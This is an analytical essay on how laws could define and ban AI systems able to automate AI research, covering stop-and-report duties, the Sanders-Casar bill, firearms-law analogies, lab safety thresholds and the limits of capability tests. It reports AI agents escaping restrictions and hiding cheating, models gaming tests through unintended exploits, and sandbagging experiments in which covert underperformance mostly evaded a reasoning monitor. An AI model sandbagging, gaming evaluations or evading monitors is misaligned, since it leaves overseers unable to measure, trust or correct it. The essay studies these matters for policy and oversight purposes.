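Rules on unexpected results usually require researchers to stop work. Under the July 2026 policy, a scientist whose work may meet the definition of dangerous research must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Both the scientist and the institution can lose their funding if an unexpected result is not recognised and reported. The treaty draft is less specific. Article IX requires each government to set up secure channels for "reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries", but it sets no deadline and doesn't guarantee that people who report their own discoveries will avoid punishment.

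EcoHealth's duty to stop and report had a numerical threshold, but the parties still disagreed about whether it had complied. A similar rule for AI would need to specify the test, the baseline method, the amount of computing power and when to measure. It might, for example, require a team to stop when a new method reaches a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 over the developer's registered method in any experiment. The regulator should also receive the raw scores automatically, so that compliance doesn't depend on the developer's reading of them.

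A duty to stop can't make staff forget what they have learned, but it can keep them from using the method in larger runs, publishing it, or giving it to agents that would build on it.

Twenty-four hours is also a long time when agents do the research. They could find an unexpected gain at midnight and run a hundred further experiments on it before anyone arrives at work. The developer would have to build the halt into the software that runs the experiments, so that a score above the limit blocks the next job until a person has reviewed it.

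## Banning systems able to do AI research

A capability-based definition bans the system itself, so it would apply before the system ran any experiments. A hospital that had a system able to do AI research would be in breach even if it used the system only to summarise medical records. The regulator would have to show that the hospital had the system and that the system could do AI research.

Proving that a company has a system is fairly easy, since companies keep records of the models they run and the chips they rent, but proving that the system can do AI research is much harder. The same model can look like a weak research assistant or a strong one, depending on the software around it, how much effort went into instructing it, and which tasks count as research.

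### What the drafter has to specify

A model on its own is a file of numbers. To do research, it needs software that gives it instructions, runs the code it writes and returns the results, as well as chips to run experiments on. A clause that covers only the bare model would therefore prohibit almost nothing. Covering the assembled system would prohibit more, but a system's ability can change without its owner doing anything. For example, a model that was lawful when someone downloaded it in March might be prohibited by June because someone else has published better agent software.

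Regulators would probably do best to judge each model together with the best tools available to the public or to its developer. Anyone holding a model would then need a grace period after the regulator announces that it has crossed the capability threshold. Even so, a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

The drafter also has to decide whether to count latent ability, which a system has but hasn't shown. If it doesn't count, a developer can stay within the law by never asking its model to do research. But if the clause counts everything that further training could bring out, it bans every model, because enough training can teach a model almost anything. The clause therefore needs a limit, such as counting only abilities that a competent team could bring out for at most 1% of the original training cost. Even that limit would usually cover abilities brought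 out by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), which Davidson and colleagues found typically costs less than 1% of the original training.

Then there is the share of research the system must be able to do. If a system does a share s of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does it k times as fast as they did, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

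A system that does half the work of AI research ten times as fast as people makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and one that does 80% of the work at that speed makes it about 3.6 times as fast. If people still do half the work, no system, however fast, can more than double the pace. A ban on systems that "automate half of AI research" would cover some that a ban on systems that "double its pace" would miss. This calculation is crude, because it assumes that people and AI take turns and that the research itself stays the same, but it shows why the law should measure automation by working time. Lines of code are a poor substitute, since Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code but hasn't made research there close to five times as fast.

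A clause that compares AI with people must specify which people. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment might pass a test set at the level of a skilled research engineer but fail one set at the level of the person who decides what the engineers work on.

The same experiment cost about $18,000 in computing. If running costs keep falling by two-thirds a year, it would cost about $6,000 after one year and $2,000 after two. A drafter might exempt systems that cost more than human researchers for the same work, on the ground that they would see little use. An exempt system would then become unlawful once it cost less than the researchers, even if the system itself had not changed.

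### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, is the leading attempt to write a capability-based ban into law. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the pause as covering systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules, after which any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

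The bill affects self-improvement most through its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six listed traits, and that deployment includes a company's internal use. The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

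The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Still, when an interviewer asked Casar in November how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to the bill. He also wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" on that subject alone.

The wording leaves most of the drafter's choices open. "Capacity" suggests that latent ability counts, but a system that "displays" a capacity might be one that has already shown it. "Automate" comes with no minimum share of the work, so it could mean all of AI research or one routine step. "Greatly accelerate" has no numerical threshold. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and even with these estimates, reasonable judges could disagree about whether Anthropic has a system that qualifies.

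Reason argues that the question about "greatly" hardly matters, because the bill covers any system that automates research, however much it speeds things up. In a September press release, the sponsors described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. The deception trait may have the same effect. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating.

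The separate definition of superintelligence is also broad, at least in the sponsors' first account of it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and any system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. A system that equalled skilled people at 40 of 100 kinds of mental work would arguably qualify, though most people wouldn't call it superintelligent.

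News reports of the introduced text suggest a higher threshold. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability. The higher threshold makes little difference to automated AI research, because the precursor trait doesn't require human-level ability in anything else.

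### The argument over its breadth

Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, expects that too wide a definition would outlaw ordinary frontier research, while one that is too narrow would cover nothing until it is too late. He also notes that recursive self-improvement "is not a binary switch". An automated search for the best training settings is already a weak form of it. He thinks no current system meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, but that does not help a developer whose model shows a precursor trait.

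The term "superintelligence" doesn't help because it is nebulous, as Gizmodo says. Even some groups that worry about superintelligence have reservations about the American bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told reporters that "a more measured approach is necessary". Britain has a similar proposal, a private member's bill against "artificial superintelligence systems" that the campaign group ControlAI drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

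The case for a broad ban starts from the July incident. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. OpenAI was running a test and had no forbidden purpose. If a system can do serious harm while its developer is trying to do something harmless, it makes sense to define prohibited systems by what they can do. The sponsors add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause development if safeguards fell behind, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

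There is also a good reason to include human-level systems. A company with one system as good as a competent researcher can run thousands of copies around the clock for as long as it can pay for the chips. If the law covered only systems better than every human researcher, the company could do this before the ban applied. Not everyone in the industry thinks the bill goes too far. The employees who endorsed it include a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

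These arguments support a low threshold better than they support an undefined one. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But medical researchers often use the same general models as everyone else. If those models have the first precursor trait, the bill's text has to include the exemption he has in mind. Otherwise, hospitals will depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

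### What the accused must know

A capability clause doesn't mention state of mind, but an American court might still require proof that the defendant knew what the system could do. In Staples v. United States (1994), the defendant had an unregistered rifle that legally counted as a machine gun because it could fire automatically. He said that it had never done so for him and that he didn't know it could. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, partly because so many Americans own guns innocently. Even more people use AI models innocently, so a court might apply the same reasoning to a company that didn't know its coding assistant could do AI research.

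The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a lower standard, since its criminal penalties reach reckless violations, according to Reason. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk that its system had a banned trait and went ahead anyway. Records of the developer's own staff using the system for research would be strong evidence. The sponsors' press release might also help the prosecutor, since a company that has read it would struggle to deny having heard that its models can automate research. A small business that rents access to the same model would have a much better defence.

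### "Easily modified" and "readily restored"

American firearms law has dealt with latent ability since 1934, because people can take a machine gun apart or disable it and later restore it. The statutes use several phrases to cover such guns, each with a fairly natural counterpart in AI.

| Firearms wording | What it covers | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| "shoots" automatically | A machine gun that works now | A system that does AI research as it stands |
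| "designed to shoot" automatically | One built to fire that way, even if a part has broken | A system trained for AI research that a software fault has stopped |
| "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically | A disabled machine gun | A system whose research ability the developer has suppressed |
| "may readily be converted" (from the definition of an ordinary firearm) | A starter pistol that someone could alter to fire bullets | A general model that could do AI research once someone adds agent software |

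"Easily be modified" seems to cover adding a new ability as well as restoring an old one, whereas the machine-gun wording covers only restoring. This could matter in court, since the developer of a general model could say that its model never had the ability to do research and so had nothing to restore.

Courts have had to decide how much work "readily" allows. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that a gun was readily restorable even though the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. In 1980 a trial court reached the opposite result for guns that needed a master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment. A 2022 federal rule listed factors to weigh, including time, expertise, equipment, expense and the availability of parts. The Supreme Court rejected a general challenge to that rule in 2025, noting that a person who had never seen a particular gun kit before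 had built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes.

An AI regulator could adopt most of those factors, but it would first have to decide whose time and money count. A leading laboratory can make nearly any modification easily because it already has the staff and chips to retrain its model, while a customer who can reach the model only over the internet may be unable to change it at all. The law should judge how easy a model is to modify by the skills and equipment of whoever actually holds it, since the same model is more dangerous in a laboratory than in an ordinary office.

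The comparison with guns is weaker because AI models keep getting easier to modify. A job that took a gunsmith eight hours in 1973 would take roughly eight hours today, but modifying a model takes less work as tools improve, and a capable coding agent can do much of it unattended. A regulator would therefore have to revisit what counts as "easy" every few months.

### Redesigning around a list

From 1994 to 2004 the United States banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons". The law banned some models by name, such as the Colt AR-15, along with any semi-automatic rifle that could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of five listed features. The features were a folding or telescoping stock, a prominent pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor (or a threaded barrel that could take one), and a grenade launcher.

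Manufacturers soon complied with the law by selling altered guns that were about as deadly as the banned ones. New versions of the AR-15 kept the pistol grip but left off the other features, and they fired the same bullets at the same rate. The maker of the TEC-9, a pistol the law also named, sold a slightly altered version called the AB-10, short for "After Ban".

This was possible because the listed features had little to do with how much harm a weapon could do. A rifle can kill without a bayonet mount, and powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal. The trait of modifying one's own functions in the Sanders-Casar bill might have a similar weakness. A developer could let a system write improvements to a copy of itself but never to the running copy, and then argue that the system doesn't modify its own functions.

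A ban based on the ability to do AI research should be harder to design around, because that ability is close to the danger. A developer that really removed its system's ability to automate research would have done what the legislature wanted. Developers would focus instead on the limits of the definition, such as how much of the work a system must be able to automate to be covered.

The 1994 law also let people keep and sell weapons made before it took effect, which made it easier to pass. The stock of exempt weapons was large but finite. A similar exemption for existing AI models would permit far more, because anyone holding an exempt model could copy it without limit, and developers could use the copies to look for better training methods.

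### Research ability and general ability

A system that can do AI research has to read technical papers, write and debug code, run statistics, and keep track of a plan over many hours. Companies sell systems that do each of these things for other purposes, and no part of a model does only AI research. Training a model to find faults in a bank's software, for example, will probably also make it better at finding faults in the software that trains AI models.

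A company has an ordinary commercial reason to build an AI system that excels at programming, even if the system could also do AI research. Nuclear regulators have an easier job because a power station can't easily run its ordinary reactors on uranium enriched for bombs, so a country that makes such uranium raises suspicion.

If a statute banned any system that could correctly carry out a small machine learning experiment from a written description, it would ban widely used coding assistants and many systems that students use for statistics homework. Hospitals, banks and software companies would have to switch to weaker models. A supporter of a general pause might accept this, but many people who support limits on self-improvement would not.

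A high threshold would still allow those products, but a developer might cross it before anyone knew. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, the speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times in eleven months, doubling roughly every 2.7 months if growth was steady. If the law had banned systems that reached 40 times, a regulator could have tested a model at 10 times and, six months later, found one at about 47 times.

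A developer may not know that a new model can do AI research until it tests the model, and by then it has already made it. Under strict liability, the developer would be guilty as soon as it found out, much like an engineer whose repair to a data pipeline produced a prohibited gain. A better rule would require the developer to test during training, stop if the results came close to the prohibited level, and secure the model. Some laboratories' safety policies already set thresholds for self-improvement in this way, though the tests behind them are hard to get right.

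A legislature could try to separate the two abilities by allowing strong coding models in general but forbidding anyone to give them the access to training code and enough chips to run experiments that makes research possible. That would protect most commercial uses. It would also move the law from a capability-based definition toward a rule on conduct, because the hospital and the laboratory could hold the same model and only the laboratory would be in breach.

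### Evasions and replies

If the clause covers only assembled systems, a developer can avoid it by keeping the parts separate. One company might sell the model, another the agent software and a third access to chips, and no one would hold a system able to do research until a customer combined them. A laboratory could do the same internally by keeping the model and the software in separate subsidiaries and connecting them only for a few hours at a time.

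Like the gun-kit rule, a statute could treat a set of parts as a complete system if the holder could readily put them together. It could also treat companies under common control as one holder. This works well against subsidiaries but less well against independent sellers, because much of the software is free and has many other uses, and a company that sells a model can't be responsible for every program that might someday use it. Judging the model with the best public tools would avoid that problem, but it would also ban some models whose owners never connect them to anything.

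A developer could also evade a capability threshold by staying just below it. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban limited new magazines to ten rounds, so makers sold ten-round magazines and shooters could carry several. In the same way, a developer could build one system that is good at proposing experiments and another that is good at running them, each just below the threshold, and use them together. The statute should therefore require testing systems in the combinations a developer could use.

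A ban should also leave a margin, because a developer that aims for a score of 39 when the limit is 40 may overshoot. At the rate of growth in Anthropic's test, a score more than doubles in three months. If inspectors tested only once a quarter, a developer would have to stop at about 18 to be reasonably sure of staying below 40 until the next test. Companies would lose much of the permitted range to this margin, so they would press for more frequent tests to shrink it.

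Suppressing an ability is the hardest evasion to deal with. A developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with AI research, which makes the model look harmless to anyone who asks. The ability usually remains, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can bring it back. The developer might intend the refusals as a safeguard, or it might plan to restore the ability as soon as the inspectors leave.

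This problem affects the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act because the new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". Removing a weapon-design ability may be feasible if the developer can filter the relevant chemistry or biology out of the training text. Removing research ability without also removing much of the model's programming skill is probably far harder. A developer ordered to do this would be tempted to train the model to refuse research requests instead and report that the ability had been removed.

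The ban needs a phrase like "easily modified", even though it is vague, because otherwise it would allow any capable system that had simply been made to refuse AI research. The regulator can define the phrase through a test in which its own team tries to restore the system's ability to do AI research, with a fixed number of staff, a fixed amount of computing power and perhaps two weeks. If the team succeeds, the system is in breach. If it fails, the developer should be safe from prosecution until tools improve enough to justify another attempt. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the team may not have been good enough or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

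## Testing whether a system can do AI research

AI companies already test whether their models can do AI research, because their own safety policies require stronger precautions once a model gets good enough at it. A regulator enforcing a capability-based ban would probably start with the same tests. So far the results carry no legal penalty, which makes it easier for a company to admit that a model has reached the threshold.

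### Where three laboratories draw the line

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives the thresholds from both policies as worded in 2025, and Anthropic's as of November 2026.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Ability or measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Effect, judged by comparison with a person |
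| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Either |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | Measured effect |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Ability |
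| Anthropic | Capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause | Measured effect |

A developer can test a model for an ability before using it, but needs months of records to detect acceleration. The drawback of such a test is that it doesn't measure acceleration, which is what people fear.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a test of whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Its current wording instead describes a company's rate of progress. The earlier wording would be easier to use in a statute because it describes a system.

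Google DeepMind's wording would cause two problems in a statute. Its acceleration threshold depends on what people have done with a model, so a powerful model that nobody has used yet doesn't meet it. In its automation threshold, "any team" could mean at least one team or whichever team you choose, which are very different levels of ability.

### How OpenAI reached its ratings

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. Three cards from the second half of 2026 show a model line approaching and then crossing the High threshold for self-improvement. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models was High. On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the same for a stronger model. GPT-6.2 Astra crossed the threshold on 17 November.

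The September decision rested on five tests:

| Test | Task | What the score compares the model with | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real faults in OpenAI's own experiments | Experienced researchers, who took hours to days | 78.05%, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High |
| KernelGen 1P | Write faster low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Existing code | Strong, according to OpenAI |
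| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model on one chip | Existing code; the best human solution saves 72.38% of the time | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a partly trained model within five hours | The finished version of the model | No verdict in words |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems, many from public competitions | Strong solutions generated by AI | No verdict in words |

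The debugging score corresponds to 32 faults out of 41, so each fault is worth about 2.4 points. The standard-error formula for benchmark scores gives a 95% range of about 65% to 91%. That precision is enough for a company deciding how carefully to guard a model. But if a statute made the threshold a legal limit, one or two lucky fixes could determine whether the developer had committed a crime.

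None of the five tests measures how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers, which is what the High threshold describes. OpenAI rightly calls its pass marks "indicative", because someone still has to judge whether a model that fixes 32 faults would help every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. OpenAI judged that it would not, noting that the model still solved only some of the difficult debugging tasks and that work on a small training set-up doesn't show that it can run a frontier one.

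Productivity figures would be more direct evidence about the threshold, but the self-improvement part of the September card includes neither productivity figures nor a staff survey. OpenAI described its research elsewhere that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that every category of research activity had increased since January and that researchers were often running several agents at once, while people still set priorities and judged results. More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since agents can produce many unnecessary experiments.

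Anthropic has relied more openly on its staff's judgment. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said the model had saturated most of its automated research tests, meaning that scores were too near the top to be informative. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 were a random sample, that result is compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. They also worked for the company whose model was under review. By the autumn, the argument at Anthropic had shifted to METR's measurements of the whole company's pace.

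OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published for the November release, separates the tests used to assess the High threshold from those reported only for information, which could help anyone who later has to defend the decision. The card covers two models released together. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the High threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) found Astra's High rating unsurprising and gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging".

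The admission did OpenAI less harm than it would have under a ban. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has been pursuing recursive self-improvement as a goal, so a High rating was partly good news for the company. The model went on sale with extra monitoring. If the same rating had made the model illegal to own, the people weighing the evidence would have had a very strong incentive to judge it not quite convincing.

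OpenAI also described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally released* model at this level, so an internal model could have reached it earlier. A ban on making or holding such a system would apply to that internal model first, but the public cards don't establish whether or when it existed.

### Tests that wear out

In December 2025, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.2 for self-improvement with four tests, which covered code changes from its own engineers, machine learning competitions (the original MLE-Bench), replicating research papers (PaperBench), and hard questions from OpenAI's own research (OPQA). Of these, only MLE-Bench remains among the five tests in the September 2026 card, and OpenAI had replaced the MLE-Bench tasks that were saturated or uninformative. OpenAI considers the revised version more informative, though it is already closer to saturation than the original was.

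OpenAI reviewed OPQA and found that some of its questions were impossible to answer under the test conditions, so models had been losing marks on them regardless of their ability. A regulator who had cited a low OPQA score as proof that a model was too weak to be dangerous would have been relying partly on those faulty questions.

Good human baselines are scarce because skilled researchers are expensive. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch. Its human baseline covers only three of those papers, too few to be a strong basis for a legal standard. On those three, people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and the best model tested on them scored 26.6%.

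Whether AI agents or human experts do better also depends on how much time they have. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, consists of seven research engineering tasks that 61 human experts attempted for eight hours at a time. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but a drafter who writes "as good as a human researcher" still has to specify how long both get.

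Some newer tests compare models with something other than people. MLE-Bench Revised ranks a solution against strong solutions that an AI system produced using a lot of computing power. PostTrainBench Lite gives full marks to any model that matches the finished version and nothing extra for beating it, so it can't distinguish agents whose models match that version from agents whose models surpass it. Both designs suit a company tracking its own progress, but a court would learn less from them about whether a system can replace researchers.

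Evaluations of other subjects can also provide evidence that a system can do AI research. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, checked whether a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals could rebuild biological AI models from published papers. The model reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card reports this under biology, but rebuilding an AI model from a paper is also AI research.

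### Passing and failing

Failing a test is weaker evidence that a system can't do AI research than passing is that it can. The system may have failed because the testers gave it bad instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or because it wasn't trying.

A hypothetical example shows why a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do AI research. A model that can do it passes the test 70% of the time, because problems with the set-up sometimes make it fail, and a model that can't passes 2% of the time by luck. After a pass, the chance that the model can do AI research rises from 50% to 97%. After a fail, it drops to 23%, which is still too high to be reassuring.

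If able models often hold back and pass only 20% of the time, a pass still means a 91% chance that the model is able, but a fail leaves that chance at 45%, close to its starting value.

A pass is convincing only if the model did the work the test was meant to require. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different, publicly known flaw from memory to get full control of the target. OpenAI warned that the perfect score on that benchmark may be inflated. In a biology test, some versions of the model inferred that each question had exactly one right answer from a test software setting with "single_true" in its name. A regulator should therefore read the logs of a pass before relying on it, and ideally repeat the test with fresh tasks.

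Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability, and it greatly affects test results. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra try to break into a widely used web browser without expert help, using up to 64 subordinate agents. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. A test that stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. PostTrainBench Lite stops after five hours, half the time allowed in the full version.

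Refusals cause a similar problem. On a biology test with a pass mark of 80%, Astra scored 63% if its refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI used the higher figure, cautiously assuming that the model could have answered the questions it declined. A capability-based statute would need to specify in advance how to count refusals, because the same answers pass under one method and fail under the other. The cautious assumption is suitable for a safety review, but it would be much harder to justify in a criminal trial, where it amounts to presuming the disputed fact.

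OpenAI treats all its scores as lower bounds on ability, since more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. This is the right way to read them, but it means that a "below High" rating describes only the ability the testers managed to find.

### When the model may be holding back

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz expects that future versions will always detect it unless OpenAI changes course. A model that detects a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but a regulator can no longer assume that it will.

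Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI measured how well GPT-6 Astra could sandbag by telling it to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring system read the model's written reasoning to spot answers it deliberately got wrong. When testers also told the model to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of these answers. The monitor had caught nearly all such answers from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which received the same instructions.

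The monitor caught none of the sandbagging on a set of software engineering tasks. OpenAI concluded that if its model tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

The model was following instructions in these experiments. When the testers asked it to underperform and mentioned only that its reasoning was under observation, it didn't hide what it was doing on the dangerous-knowledge questions. The results are therefore evidence that it can deceive testers, but not that it tends to. Still, the ability alone undermines the use of test results as proof that a system lacks a capability. A developer could previously argue that its monitors would have noticed a model holding back, but that argument is now weak.

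A developer can also make a model underperform on a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official tests worked as designed but missed this, and researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars. Inspectors of AI systems would similarly learn a lot by watching what a model does in the developer's ordinary research, where poor performance would harm the developer.

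### Using the findings in court

Courts may soon have to decide whether a system can do AI research. A group of California nonprofits has asked a court to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. According to EconoTimes, the complaint names seven legal entities belonging to five groups of AI developers. If the case reaches trial, the plaintiffs will need evidence of what the systems can do, and the defendants hold almost all of it.

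Under American rules of evidence, an opponent can generally use a company's own statements against it, so plaintiffs or prosecutors could put OpenAI's High rating before a jury. A company would find it harder to use its own report that a model fell short of such a rating, because courts distrust self-serving statements. In 1943 the Supreme Court refused to let a railway introduce its own report on a crossing accident as a routine business record, reasoning that the railway's business was running trains. A developer could still call the testers as witnesses and let the other side question them.

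OpenAI corrected several medical test scores 19 days after publishing the Astra card because someone had misconfigured the tests. It also expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. Open corrections are a good sign in research, but a lawyer would ask what else was misconfigured. The lawyer would also raise the launch publicity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) appeared on the day that OpenAI reported the model to be below High for self-improvement. The AGI claim and the below-High rating can both be true, since there is no agreed test for AGI, but a jury might need convincing.

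Federal judges also screen expert evidence for reliability, and they can consider the method's known error rate. An expert can calculate how much a debugging score varies by chance, but no one can currently measure how often a capable model sandbags without being caught, which is the most important source of error.

The burden of proof may decide more cases than the tests do. If a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system can do AI research, a clear pass with good logs might be enough, and anything less will usually end in acquittal. If a licence requires the developer to prove that the system can't do AI research, no existing test is sufficient. A regulator could settle for an independent team's failed attempt to elicit the ability, as in the fixed-budget test for suppressed abilities.

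Outside testers need enough time and access to assess a model independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent. Summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing from up to 80% of some long runs. An outside expert with this level of access would be poorly placed to testify about what the model can't do. SecureBio and the security company Irregular tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, but the self-improvement part of the card describes no outside testing.

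Companies in the United States have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a regulator with the right powers could compel them to hand over test logs and internal assessments. The regulator should also require developers to keep the exact version of the model they tested. Otherwise, the parties will end up disputing whether the system examined in court is the same one.

A treaty body would depend even more on evidence held by the other side, since the state accused of a breach may also be protecting the laboratory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania had known about mines in its waters that damaged British warships. The court allowed more reliance on inference and circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the direct evidence would be, but it required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable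 doubt. A state that refused to let inspectors test a model could face similar reasoning, although a state protecting ordinary commercial secrets would also refuse.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The bill that Rep. George Whitesides introduced in August 2026 would give the federal government some of this evidence. It is H.R. 10180, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, and Rep. Pat Harrigan is the Republican co-sponsor. The bill doesn't ban anything or set a capability threshold. The sponsors argue that the government can't tell how fast AI companies are handing research over to their systems, partly because the public doesn't always see the most advanced ones.

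Some AI companies let the government test models before release under written agreements called memorandums of understanding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would forbid the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, from signing such an agreement with a frontier developer unless the agreement meets two conditions. The developer must agree to disclose, at the director's request, how much AI systems contributed to the model's research and development, and the testing must include the model's ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research or development.

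The disclosures could include figures the developer already keeps "in the ordinary course of business", an estimate of how much AI work went ahead without human review, and the method behind the estimate. The existing figures are probably the most valuable, because a company that uses a number to assign staff and chips has a reason to get it right that it lacks when it produces a number for an inspector.

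The estimate of unreviewed work will be ambiguous because the bill doesn't define human review. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training code in a week. Other agents check 600, an engineer approves 300 after looking at each for a few seconds, and people read the last 100 properly. The company could report that 60% of the work had no human review, or 90%, and defend either figure. Asking for the method would at least show how the company counted, and the agency could compare companies if it set a standard definition.

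"Facilitate" is also easy to satisfy. A model that tidies up a researcher's code without being asked has arguably facilitated AI development on its own. That breadth does little harm in a bill that only requires measurements, but the phrase would be too broad for a prohibition.

The conditions bind the agency's director, not the developer. A company that signs no agreement has no obligations to the government under the bill, and one that dislikes the new disclosures could stop offering its models for testing, which would leave the government knowing less than before. The Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) presents the absence of new mandates as an advantage, and that absence may well help the bill pass. A separate House bill would go further by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, according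 to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The required test also comes before deployment, when a model may already have been doing research inside the company for months. The agency might never test a model that the company doesn't release. It would separately have to assess trends in AI research ability from the disclosures and other information, so it could ask about internal use when it tests a later model. But the disclosures concern the research behind the model under evaluation, and the bill gives the agency no power to inspect an unreleased model.

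The bill also does not settle whether prosecutors could use the figures. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, so a developer that invented an estimate would risk prosecution, though a generous reading of "human review" would be hard to prosecute as a lie. If Congress later passed a ban, it would have to decide whether disclosures made under a voluntary testing agreement could be evidence against the companies that made them. Allowing this would help prosecutors in the first few cases, but companies would probably then stop signing the agreements.

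## The same five projects under each definition

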